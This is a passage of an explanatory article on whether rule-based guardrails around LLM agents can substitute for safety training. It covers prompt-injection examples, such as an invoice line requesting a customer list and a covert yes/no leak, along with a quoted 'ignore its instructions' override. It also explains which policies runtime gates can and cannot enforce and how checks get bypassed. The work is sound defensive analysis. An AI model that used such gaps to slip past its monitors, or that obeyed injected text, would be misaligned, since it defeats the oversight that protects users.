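# Can rule-based guardrails replace safety training in language model agents?

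## Agents, safety training and rule-based checks

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as sending email, moving money, editing files or running commands on a server. To keep an agent from doing harm, developers can train the model so that it rarely proposes harmful actions, which is called safety training. They can also write fixed rules in ordinary program code, outside the model, that stop a harmful action before it runs. These rules are called guardrails, though the industry also uses that word for other things.

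Safety training and rule-based checks overlap, since an action that the model never proposes needs no rule to stop it. If a company's model misbehaves more often than the company would like, can better rules limit the harm to no more than a better-trained model would have caused?

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) calls this software the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.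 According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop typically stops when the model replies without a tool call, when an error occurs or when the agent reaches a maximum number of turns.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. A user forwards a plumber's invoice for 180 dollars and asks the assistant to pay it. The model produces `transfer(plumber, 180)`, which is only a text request for a payment; no money has moved yet. The orchestrator then makes the payment and returns a confirmation, the model proposes an email to the plumber, and the loop ends with a short note to the user. A check on actions runs after the model proposes an action and before the orchestrator executes it.

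The loop is vulnerable because the invoice goes into the same text as the user's request, and current models do not rigorously separate instructions from outside material (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*). In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide a line in the invoice that asks for the customer list, and the model may obey it as though the user had typed it. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. If a user writes "email Mike about the project update", the agent may pick the wrong Mike and send him something confidential.

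Ray gives the assistant three policies. He leaves the payment cap as a variable; take it to be 500 dollars.

- The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than 500 dollars in total to any one recipient in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

### What safety training changes

Safety training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which text it produces, and so changes how often it proposes something harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, and training then favours the responses they prefer and penalises the others. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers use those critiques in the next round of training. Díaz and colleagues describe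 adversarial training for agents, in which developers show the model many prompt injections along with the response they want, usually to ignore the planted instruction or flag it. Enough of this training should make the assistant less likely to act on the hidden line in the invoice.

Safety training can only make unsafe behavior less likely. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, call its assurance statistical rather than formal, because the training examples cover only a small sample of an effectively unlimited range of situations. They also note that models trained to be cautious tend to refuse harmless requests.

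The gains from a better model can still be large. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark with written rules of conduct, such as one that bars an airline agent from helping with a ticket once the customer has flown part of it. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. GPT-5 is also a more able model overall, so the whole drop can't be attributed to safety training. A 20% violation rate is also still high for a task such as issuing refunds.

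### Where an outside check can sit

Engineers can put a check at four places around the loop. The first is the input, before the model reads the user's message. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The message has to pass length limits, lists of forbidden terms, text-pattern checks and a couple of small models that look for unsafe content. These checks cover only part of what an agent's model reads, unless they also run on every document and web page that a tool returns.

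Filters can also check the output, the text that the model writes for the user. They look for hate speech, instructions for self-harm, leaked personal details and similar content. They suit a chatbot better than an agent. For example, the string `delete_user(7731)`, from *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026), is inoffensive as text, but whether it is harmful depends on whether the user wanted that account deleted.

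Rules can therefore be applied to the tool call itself. Google's version, which it calls a policy engine, intercepts each request to use a tool and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule that blocks any purchase over 500 dollars and asks for confirmation between 100 and 500. The engine can also take earlier steps into account. Another of their rules stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the organisation if it has just processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) focuses on the distinction between this kind of check and an output filter. It treats the two as complementary, with the filter placed between the model and the user, and the tool-call check between the model's proposals and the systems they would change.

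Finally, limits can be set in the operating environment, where they hold whatever the model proposes. For example, keeping only 2,000 dollars in a bank account limits how much the assistant can lose, even if every other check fails. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricts which files and network addresses its agents can reach and where their code runs. Anthropic reportedly had to revise those designs after failures along network routes it had deliberately left open. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a similar approach by Google's engineers in a demonstration agent that handles refunds, where the model does the reasoning while sandboxes and fixed checks on inputs and outputs enforce the limits.

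### Rules and learned judges

OpenAI's guide lists both language-model classifiers and simple text patterns as guardrails. Hong and colleagues call the classifiers neural guardrails and the text patterns symbolic guardrails. The question of whether guardrails can replace safety training concerns only the symbolic ones, which make up the rule layer.

A rule layer is deterministic code, so it always returns the same verdict for the same proposed action and recorded history. An engineer can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it. To enforce a daily cap of 500 dollars per recipient, the code keeps a running total for each recipient and checks before each transfer whether the new total would exceed the cap. It would allow a transfer of 300 dollars in the morning but block one of 250 dollars to the same recipient that afternoon, because the total would reach 550 dollars. Revocation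 is simpler to enforce because the code only has to check a switch before each transfer.

A learned judge is a second model or classifier that scores how dangerous an action looks, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold. The judge misses some harmful actions and blocks some harmless ones (false blocks). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Like the agent, the judge is a model that reads text, so an attacker who controls the text of an action can write it to mislead the judge, as Yang (2026) warns in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

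Some real products combine rules with language models. Hong and colleagues point to NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, where developers write programmable rules but judge models help run them, and to GuardAgent, where a language model writes the guardrail code. The policy on personal data also needs both kinds of check. A rule can check exactly whether a recipient is on the approved list, but it can't reliably detect personal data in the body of an email, beyond easy patterns such as card numbers, so Ray leaves that part of the policy to a fallible judge.

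Determinism makes a rule layer repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. A rule that fails to match a dangerous command will fail to match it every time. The layer's designers can prove only that it carries out the rules as written.

### What substitution would take

Let *q* be the unsafe proposal rate, the share of tasks in which the model proposes a harmful action, and let *m* be the miss rate, the share of those proposals that the rule layer lets through. Then

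harm rate = *q* × *m*.

If the assistant proposes something harmful in 2% of tasks and the rules miss 10% of such proposals, harm occurs in 0.2% of tasks. If a less aligned model proposes harm in 20% of tasks, the miss rate has to fall to 1% to keep the harm rate the same. The rules therefore replace lost alignment only if their miss rate, *m*, falls by the same factor as the rate of harmful proposals, *q*, rises. Treating the τ²-Bench figures as rough values of *q*, a company that kept GPT-4o instead of moving to GPT-5 would need rules with a miss rate 2.6 times lower to have the same harm rate.

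The formula separates two quantities that safety tests often merge. If testers count only the harm that occurs, a bad model behind good rules looks the same as a good model. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that a blocked action is no sign of alignment and that evaluations rarely record the attempts. The formula also omits the size of the harm. Anthropic describes the risk of a deployed agent as the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, and says that training lowers the likelihood while limits on the environment cap the damage. A 500-dollar cap may be worth having even if it barely changes how often things go wrong.

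A larger problem is that *m* depends on the model as well as the rules. It is an average over the harmful actions that a particular model proposes, and a differently aligned model proposes different ones. Suppose that the assistant's cap rule catches every excessive transfer, while its check for personal data misses 40% of leaks. The figures below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other figures.

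| Model | Tasks with an over-cap transfer | Tasks with a data leak | *q* | *m* | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better aligned | 1% | 1% | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| B, worse, proposes more transfers | 9% | 1% | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| C, worse, proposes more leaks | 0% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Models B and C are equally bad as measured by *q*. With the same rules in place, B is no more harmful than A, while C is ten times as harmful as A. So the rules can replace all of the missing alignment or none of it, depending on whether they catch the additional bad proposals.

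Yang's measurements show how much *m* can vary in practice. He ran one set of 174 text-matching rules over several collections of labelled actions. On one collection, the rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked. They missed 52.9% on another, which covered cloud credentials, databases and software packages, areas the rules were not written for. If *q* stayed constant, that difference would mean nearly nine times as much harm. The 6.1% figure makes the rules look better than they are, because the developers had added rules whenever a case in that collection exposed a gap. People or language models also composed these actions for the test, so the comparison shows that *m* depends heavily on the mix of actions, but not how much a change in alignment would alter that mix. Neither collection tested the rules against an attacker, and one who knew the rules could write an action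 that none of them matches.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. An assistant that cannot send 600 dollars may give up, ask the user, or try two payments under another name. Ray shows that when this happens, error rates from runs without blocking do not necessarily predict what happens with blocking. Multiplying a *q* from one test by an *m* from another therefore gives a first estimate at best.

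### Three positions

Researchers and laboratories disagree about how to divide the work between safety training and rule-based checks. One group holds that guarantees should come from enforcement outside the model. Hong and colleagues give a practical reason. A company that could lose a patient database in a single incident needs to rule out certain actions, and a model that usually behaves well cannot do that. Li and Zhao go further, claiming that action safety "cannot be installed in weights". They argue that the harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted, and that the grant does not appear in the text the model reads. They even see a case for removing defences from the model. Their premise looks too strong, since a developer can write the 500-dollar cap into the standing instructions, which the model does read. Doing so does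 not guarantee that the model will obey the cap, however, and Hong and colleagues' argument depends only on that lack of a guarantee.

The opposing view is that only the model's own judgement can cover cases that nobody listed. A forged invoice for 400 dollars, for example, breaks none of the assistant's three policies. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026 according to Fortune (2026), says that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and generally favours good values and judgement. It makes an exception where errors are so serious that predictability matters most, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. But the document discusses rules that the model learns to follow, not code around the model, so it supports the claim about unlisted cases but not the stronger claim that training makes outside checks unnecessary. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are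 Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) rebuts that stronger claim on the grounds that if safety depends only on the model, there is no other safeguard when the model fails.

Google takes the third position, that an agent needs both safety training and rule-based checks. Díaz and colleagues write that fixed restrictions lack the sense of context a versatile agent requires, that a model's judgement remains open to manipulation, and that neither is enough alone. OpenAI's guide likewise recommends layering several specialised guardrails. Anthropic also belongs in this group, although it told InfoQ's readers much the same as Hong and colleagues about where the hard boundary lies. In a text on trustworthy agents, it adds that someone can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured orchestrator or an overly permissive tool. There is no contradiction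 in this, because a guarantee about listed actions is different from sensible behaviour in unlisted ones. But agreeing that an agent needs both does not settle how much of one can replace the other, which a company has to know when it chooses between paying for a better model and paying for better rules.

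## How a rule layer decides, and which policies it can enforce

How much a company gains by paying for better rules depends on which policies rules can enforce. A few lines of code can bring the miss rate to zero for some policies, whatever model proposes the actions, but there are others for which no check that runs before each action can do that, however carefully an engineer writes it. Computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between these two kinds of policy before language model agents existed.

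### One decision, step by step

The code below enforces two of the assistant's policies: the daily cap of $500 per recipient and the ban on sending anything after revocation.

```
function check(call):
    if revoked and call.tool in {send_email, transfer}:
        return BLOCK
    if call.tool == transfer:
        if call.amount <= 0:
            return BLOCK
        key = (call.to, today())
        if spent[key] + call.amount > 500:
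            return BLOCK
        spent[key] = spent[key] + call.amount
    return ALLOW
```

The orchestrator intercepts each tool call that the model proposes, runs this function on it, and executes the tool only if the function returns ALLOW. The function reads the revocation switch, the date, and the amount already paid to this recipient today, none of which the model can change. If the new total is within the cap, the function records the payment and returns ALLOW.

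Suppose the model proposes four payments to the plumber in one day.

| Proposed payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | allow | $200 |
| $250 | $200 | $450 | allow | $450 |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | block | $450 |
| $50 | $450 | $500 | allow | $500 |

The blocked payment leaves the total at 450 dollars because no money moved, so a payment of 50 dollars is still within the limit. If the code counted proposed payments instead of completed ones, the total would be 550 dollars and it would wrongly block the 50-dollar payment.

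Small details can break the guarantee. The recipient and the amount come from the model's own request, so the payment tool must receive exactly the values that the function checked. The date must come from a trusted clock, because otherwise the model could get a new allowance by entering tomorrow's date. Without the test for amounts at or below zero, a transfer of minus 300 dollars would lower the running total. The comparison and the update must also happen in one indivisible step. If the total is 450 dollars and the orchestrator handles two payments of 50 dollars at the same moment, both checks may read 450 and both payments may go through.

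The function blocks the 100-dollar payment regardless of why the model proposed it, whether the cause was a hidden instruction in an invoice, a misread number or a model with bad aims. For breaches of this policy, the miss rate *m* is therefore zero for every model, and the harm rate *q* × *m* stays at zero however much a loss of safety training raises *q*.

### What the rest of the system has to guarantee

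The cap works only if the agent can't move money without triggering the check. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out three conditions for a reference monitor, the component that controls access to a computer system. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the monitor must be tamperproof and small enough to analyse and test completely.

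For an agent, the first condition means that every route to a real effect has to pass through the check. This is difficult with tools that run code, because one tool call can contain many actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule system that inspects a Python program before the agent runs it, for example by looking in the source code for web addresses outside an approved list. The paper calls this a sufficient first safeguard and notes that analyzing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Such a rule might miss an address that the program assembles only while it runs. If the program can also read the bank's access key, it can pay someone without ever calling `transfer`. The company therefore has to keep the key behind the check and close the other network routes. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* also lists direct access from the model to a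 company's internal services as a threat, because it bypasses every layer in between.

The rules and everything they read, including the running totals, the approved list and the clock, have to be protected from tampering. This condition isn't met if a coding agent can edit the file that holds its own rules. Researchers sometimes just assume the condition is met. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which describes a rule system for vetting tools and authorising their use, assumes that the enforcement code runs correctly and that outside tools cannot interfere with it. That is a normal way to limit a research problem, but a company that deploys such a system has to make both assumptions true.

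The check above is short enough for one person to read in a minute, so it seems to meet Anderson's third condition. A learned judge has too many weights to meet it. But the check's guarantee also depends on the payment tool, the clock and the code that turns the name "plumber" into an account number. Approving `transfer(plumber, 180)` does not protect the user if the tool sends the money elsewhere. Ravindran and Deochake tested their system on 16 tools, half of them altered to do something malicious while keeping their original descriptions. Their rules classified 88% of the tools correctly using evidence from descriptions, system calls and trial runs.

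In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder built on Anderson's study with a principle about what the monitor should permit. Under this principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Paying the plumber's invoice requires only permission to transfer 180 dollars to the plumber, and perhaps to email him. If someone has injected a request for the customer list into the invoice, the attempt fails because the assistant has no permission to read that list, even if nobody foresaw the attack and wrote a rule against it.

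Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because an agent's job changes. It might pay a bill now and arrange a trip an hour later. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, point out that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, while a policy made for one task is too narrow for any other. Following the principle therefore requires a new set of permissions for each task, and someone or something has to write them.

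### Rule languages in research and in products

Engineers usually write these permissions in a small, purpose-built language. In AgentSpec, each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test, and a response. For example, one rule runs before any transfer and asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member. When no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so the rules miss harmful actions that their writers did not foresee.

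Progent makes the opposite choice and blocks any call that no rule permits, which turns unforeseen actions into blocked ones, harmless ones included. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. A policy for the invoice task could look like this, in a slightly simplified notation:

```
allow  transfer    when { to == "plumber" and amount <= 180 }
allow  send_email  when { to == "plumber" }
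forbid transfer    when { amount > 500 }
```

When the model proposes a tool call, Progent checks that tool's `forbid` rules before its `allow` rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If Progent blocks the call, the agent by default receives an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments.

Writing a policy for every request by hand would take too much work, so a language model writes it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the messaging service Slack, so the policy has to permit more actions. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The model that updates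 the policy also reads this instruction, which could cause it to add permission to forward the inbox.

Progent guards against this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about values such as numbers and strings can be true. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a policy P permits. If the solver finds that the new policy P′ permits nothing that P did not already permit, so that

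A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, which can come from a person or from a preset choice. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, and it holds even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the updates.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against agents that handle banking, messaging, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test imitated a careless user by accepting every request to widen the policy, so monotonic confinement could not have contributed to that result. The protection came from policies written by GPT-4o, which also ran the agent. Its first policy alone, written before it had read any outside material, reduced the attack rate to 2.5%. Progent enforces its rules deterministically,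 but how well they protect the user still depends on a language model. That model is in a safer position, though, because at first it reads only what the user wrote.

Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they can limit a single transfer to 500 dollars but can't limit the day's total. All four of the plumber's payments would pass, for a total of 600 dollars. The policy-writing model could lower the limit after each payment, but then a language model would be doing the arithmetic, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

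Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a rule layer with a similar design and announced its general release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request against policies stored outside the agent's code. Customers must meet the first of Anderson's conditions themselves, because the product checks only the traffic that goes through the gateway. They write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language with `permit` and `forbid` rules. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a request is allowed only if it matches at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule.

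Cedar also judges each request by itself, so it has the same gap as Progent. But this approach supports auditing and automated reasoning, which both depend on a request getting the same answer regardless of what came before, according to an InfoQ (2026) article on Dogwood, AWS's newer policy language. AWS uses automated reasoning to warn customers about policies that are too permissive, are too restrictive or contain conditions that can never be met.

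Dogwood adds conditions about earlier events, so a customer can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total under a budget. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can only use the history of a single session. A 500-dollar daily cap written this way would hold only if all of the day's payments fell into one session. Two sessions with 450 dollars in payments each would both pass, although the total would be 900 dollars. To enforce the assistant's actual policy, the company would have to keep the total somewhere that all sessions share, such as the payment service.

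Dogwood rules can also use the output of a learned classifier, such as a score for how much a text resembles a prompt attack. The rule compares that score with a threshold exactly, but the score is still a model's estimate. What a rule guarantees therefore depends on where its inputs come from, as well as on the language it is written in.

### Which policies a check can enforce

A better rule language would remove some of these gaps but not all of them. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that execution monitors, programs that watch another program run and stop it before it takes a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a requirement whose violation can always be detected after a finite number of steps.

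We can model a run of the agent as an infinite sequence of actions and a policy *P* as the set of sequences it permits. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* starts with a bad prefix, a finite stretch after which every continuation violates *P*. The payments of 200, 250 and 100 dollars form a bad prefix for the cap, because no later action can undo the breach. For revocation, a bad prefix is any finite sequence in which the assistant sends something after the user has revoked its access.

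The requirement that the assistant eventually confirm every payment has no bad prefixes. After a payment and a thousand unrelated actions, the confirmation might still come next, so a monitor can never establish that the assistant has broken the policy and stop the run on that basis.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back and release them later. Such a monitor can enforce the confirmation policy. It holds each payment in a buffer until the model produces the confirmation, then executes both, so no payment goes through without a confirmation.

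That solution only works if actions can be delayed, which is often impossible in an agent loop. For example, the model proposes a payment, the orchestrator makes it, and the next step depends on the result. Ray worked out what a gate can still do when it has to decide before each irreversible action, based on the actions already executed and the one proposed. He requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the executed actions never contain a bad prefix, whatever the model proposes. He also requires it to be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the model proposes complies with the policy.

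Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands for a policy that permits at least one sequence if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell bad prefixes from acceptable ones. In terms of the earlier formula, soundness means a miss rate of zero for every possible model, and transparency means that the gate never falsely blocks a model that complies. So for these policies a company doesn't have to trade safety against usefulness.

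The condition on memory explains why Progent and Cedar have trouble with the cap. The gate has to block a 100-dollar payment after 450 dollars of payments that day, but allow the same call on a day without earlier payments. A rule that checks only the current call gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

One half of the proof is simple. If the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise bad prefixes, the gate blocks exactly the actions that would complete one. The executed actions then never contain a bad prefix, and the gate never blocks a model that complies with the policy.

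The confirmation policy illustrates the other half. Suppose the model proposes a payment and after that only reads messages, forever.

1. The gate has to allow the payment. The next action might be the confirmation, in which case the whole sequence would comply, and a transparent gate may not interfere with a sequence that complies.
2. The gate has to allow the first message to be read, because the sequence "pay, read, confirm" would also comply.
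3. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

The gate thus allows an endless run with a payment and no confirmation, which the policy forbids. It could have prevented this only by blocking the payment, but that would also have blocked payments in runs where the confirmation was about to follow. No gate can be both sound and transparent for this policy. Ray's general proof uses the same construction. Every policy that is not a safety property forbids some sequence in which every finite beginning is also the beginning of a permitted sequence, so the gate has to allow that sequence one step at a time. He also shows that replacing the payment with another action does not help, because a different action disturbs runs that comply and an equivalent payment leaves the original problem in place. Random choices by the gate do not help either.

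An engineer who meets such a policy can often change the problem. If the payment tool can hold a payment until someone confirms it, the engineer can use the buffer that Ligatti and colleagues used. The engineer can also replace the policy with a nearby safety property, such as "never make a payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce that rule, which limits unconfirmed payments to one. AgentSpec rules can also fire when the agent finishes its task and carry out an action of their own. Since real agents stop after a limited number of turns, such a rule could send any missing confirmations at the end. This works only if ordinary code can produce the confirmation. If the confirmation requires a judgement, such as whether the plumber did the work, the model has to make it.

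Adding a deadline to a required action does not let a gate enforce it. If the policy demands a confirmation within an hour, a violation occurs at a finite point, when the hour has passed. But the passage of time completes the bad prefix, and a gate cannot block time. In Ray's model, the gate decides on every event in the sequence. He notes that in 2013 David Basin and colleagues had already distinguished the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

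The theorem implies that a gate can stop a badly trained model from taking an action but can't make it take one it otherwise wouldn't. If safety training also makes a model report its mistakes, warn the user about a risk or finish a job that would be dangerous to abandon, a layer that only allows and blocks actions cannot replace that part of the training.

The theorem also takes the answers to certain factual questions as given. The policy on emailing personal data has the form of a safety property, because an email that leaks data breaks the policy as soon as it is sent. But a learned judge has to recognise the personal data, so the gate guarantees only that the assistant never sends an unapproved recipient a text that the judge has flagged. If the judge fails to flag a text that contains personal data, the gate lets it through.

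### Checking the rules before using them

A typing error can give a rule conditions that never hold, so the rule never blocks an action. A company with a few hundred rules would want to find such errors before an incident, but Ray shows that if the rule language is expressive enough, no program can detect them in every set of rules.

If a rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no software can always determine whether a given set of rules will ever block an action. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a simple machine with two such counters can carry out any computation that a computer can. An engineer can therefore write rules that imitate a given program, one step per action of the agent, and block an action only if the program finishes. Software that could always determine whether such rules ever block anything could also determine whether any given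 program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

The gate still works despite this result, because deciding on an action only requires carrying out one step of its rules, which is easy. But the company can't get an answer in advance for every possible set of rules.

Ray then describes a restricted kind of rule for which software can always find the answer. Counters may only go up. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. Rules that keep a separate counter for each recipient must treat every recipient independently. The payment cap meets these restrictions, and two simplifications then make it possible to check every case.

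First, once a recipient's total is above 500 dollars, its exact size doesn't matter, because the total never goes down and every further test gives the same result. In whole dollars, the software therefore needs to consider only 502 values instead of infinitely many: 0 to 500, and one more that stands for everything above.

The second simplification is that the software can check a single recipient and draw a conclusion about all of them. Any sequence of payments that breaks the cap breaks it for a particular recipient, so removing the payments to everyone else leaves a shorter sequence that still breaks it. Revocation needs no counter. The daily reset uses counters but doesn't need to lower them, because each recipient has a separate counter for each day, starting at zero.

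With these restrictions, the memory the analysis needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though its running time may grow much faster. Ray supports the proof with a program that compared the simplified version with the original for caps of up to three and sequences of up to five actions. He presents this as a check for mistakes, not as a machine-verified proof.

Ordinary business rules can fall outside the restricted kind. If a refund restores the recipient's allowance, the counter has to go down. If a company wants to keep a customer's refunds from exceeding that customer's payments, the rule has to compare two counters. A gate can easily enforce both rules, and software may well be able to analyse a particular set of them, but Ray's result no longer guarantees that the analysis is possible. A company that values this analysis has a reason to keep its rules simple,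 even where a more complicated rule would match its policy more closely.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

A rule layer cannot enforce some other policies because no single run of the agent contains the violation. The most important is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that secret information not affect what an outsider can observe.

Suppose the assistant can read a confidential customer list, and an outsider emails to ask whether to meet on Tuesday or Wednesday. A hidden instruction tells the assistant to answer "Tuesday" if a firm called Acme is on the list and "Wednesday" if it isn't. The assistant replies "Tuesday". Neither the text of its reply nor the log of the run contains anything confidential, but the outsider learns that Acme is a customer because the assistant would have answered "Wednesday" if Acme had not been on the list.

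Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). Under an ordinary property, each run is either permitted or forbidden, and a system satisfies the property if all its runs are permitted. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of runs a system could produce. The Acme example shows that noninterference cannot be an ordinary property.

- An assistant that always answers "Tuesday" leaks nothing. Its possible runs are "Acme on the list, Tuesday" and "Acme not on the list, Tuesday", so an ordinary property would have to permit both.
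- An assistant that always answers "Wednesday" leaks nothing either, so the property would also have to permit "Acme on the list, Wednesday" and "Acme not on the list, Wednesday".
- All four runs are now permitted. But the leaking assistant produces only runs from this list, namely "Acme on the list, Tuesday" and "Acme not on the list, Wednesday". The property would have to accept it as well.

A gate checks one run at a time, so it cannot distinguish the leaking assistant from a harmless one that happens to answer "Tuesday". More memory or a better rule language would not change this.

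A gate can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages to outsiders once the assistant has read the customer list. This rule is a safety property, and under it outsiders see nothing that could depend on the list's contents. But it also blocks harmless replies, such as those about a meeting. Google's rule on outside email after contact with suspicious data has a similar drawback, although it guards against manipulation rather than leaks. Systems that track where each piece of data came from try to block less while keeping the guarantee.

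### Deterministic and correct rules

All of these theorems take the policy as given, so they offer no protection against a rule that misstates what the company wanted.

An April 2026 version of AWS's documentation described a refund tool that had to limit refunds to "$500 or less". The Cedar rule meant to enforce this limit permitted only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500 every time. This error is harmless, and a test with the amount 500 would reveal it. But a rule with the comparison sign reversed would be just as deterministic, and it would permit every refund above $500.

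Errors of this kind become more likely when a language model translates the requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Writing in that language is harder than writing a spending limit, so the figures do not carry over to Cedar or Progent. Dantas and colleagues also give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty. Even so, the figures are a reason to test a translated rule before trusting it.

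Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. With rules that people wrote, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, and the share of safe instructions it completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 70.96% of the hazardous cases. The same software enforced both sets of rules with equal consistency, so the difference came from the rules' content. The perfect score is probably too favourable, because the people who wrote the rules worked from descriptions of the risks in the test.

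A rule can also match its written requirement exactly and still allow an action that nobody wanted. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* reports a trial of a business application in which a model twice changed the wrong record. The application's checks passed both changes because the user had permission to make them and the requests were in the proper form. The checks had no information about which record the user meant, and the system could have gotten it only by asking the user.

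A rule with a gap fails there every time, so an attacker who finds the gap can exploit it until someone closes it. This consistency also lets an engineer reproduce the failure, correct the rule and confirm that the correction works. Retraining a model does not give the same certainty that it won't repeat a mistake.

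## Rules that limit what untrusted data can influence

The rules described so far allow or block an action based on what it does, so they are little help when a harmful action looks just like a harmless one. A user may have requested a 180-dollar payment to a new account, or a stranger may have caused it by planting a line in an invoice, and the tool call can be the same in both cases. The difference is where the instruction came from, which ordinary code can record. This makes prompt injection the strongest case for replacing training with rules.

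*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Websites used to insert whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could enter their own command. Parameterized queries solved this problem, after better detection of malicious input had failed to, because they fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text is added. A language model has no equivalent, since ordinary language has no grammar that marks some sentences as commands and others as data. The software around the model therefore has to keep the two separate.

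### Labels and how they spread

To do this, the software attaches a label to each piece of data that records its provenance, meaning where it came from and whether that source is trusted. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted. When a computation combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive label among them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation as ⊔:

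T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U.

A total that adds a figure from the invoice to a figure from the user is therefore untrusted.

Labels can also protect secrets. In that case a label lists the people who may read the data, and only people on every list may read a combination. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a price list, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, then a summary of both has the label

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla},

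and the system would not send it to Ana.

Costa and colleagues build two basic policies from these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

Labels spread too far when a language model processes the data, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the model's input influenced its output. The software therefore has to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Once the assistant reads one outside email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks every later payment, including harmless ones.

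### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

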